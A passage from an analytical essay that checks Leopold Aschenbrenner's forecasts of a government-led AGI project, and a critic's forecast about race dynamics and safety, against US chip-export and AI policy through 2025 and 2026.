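| Democracies form a coalition to build AGI | No |

Aschenbrenner's vaguest predictions have held up best. He wrote that the government would be in charge "one way or another", and that the Project need not look like nationalization. Enough defence contracts might satisfy some versions of that forecast, but the Pentagon was already buying software from technology companies when he made it. His more surprising predictions, a merger and trillions from Congress, have not come true. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* notes that the main appropriation for chips was still the roughly $50 billion that Congress approved in 2022, a fortieth of $2 trillion, the least that "trillions" could mean.

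Aschenbrenner also seems to have misjudged how the government would treat China and US allies. The administration scrapped a rule limiting the worldwide spread of advanced chips in May 2025. In November it authorised the export of 70,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, although Aschenbrenner had asked whether anyone would have done the Manhattan Project in the UAE. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell powerful H200 chips to China with a 25 per cent levy on the revenue, which a government would be unlikely to allow if it believed the race would decide its survival.

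These results are provisional, since some of his deadlines fall in 2028. The government's intervention against two leading models in June 2026 showed that it can act quickly when alarmed, and a worse incident could still lead to the Project. But so far, frightening demonstrations have led to a voluntary accord, a reporting system and a study, a much milder response than he expected.

### The critics' forecast so far

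Futerman thought that race talk and some concern for safety were unlikely to coexist for long, a prediction that fits 2025 better than 2026. In 2025 the administration constantly talked about winning, opposed regulation and removed the word "safety" from the name of its AI institute. In 2026 it still said that America had to lead, but it also intervened against dangerous models, demanded incident reports and discussed AI safety with China.

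His explanation for the neglect of safety, national securitization, also fits only partly, because the chip sales show that the administration often treated AI as a business. Officials who want to help an industry have commercial reasons to oppose regulation, and they can cite competition with China to make that opposition sound patriotic. If commerce was the main motive, persuading AI safety researchers to avoid national-security language would have changed little.

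The government has not yet had to choose between acting on a clear warning of lost control and avoiding a clear danger of falling behind China, which would be the hardest test of both forecasts. The Super Intelligence Force, whose 120 days end on 12 February 2027, may bring that choice closer. If its work on model control leads to binding limits that slow American labs, Futerman will have underestimated what a government in a race can do for safety. If the limits remain voluntary after another serious incident, his case will look considerably stronger.
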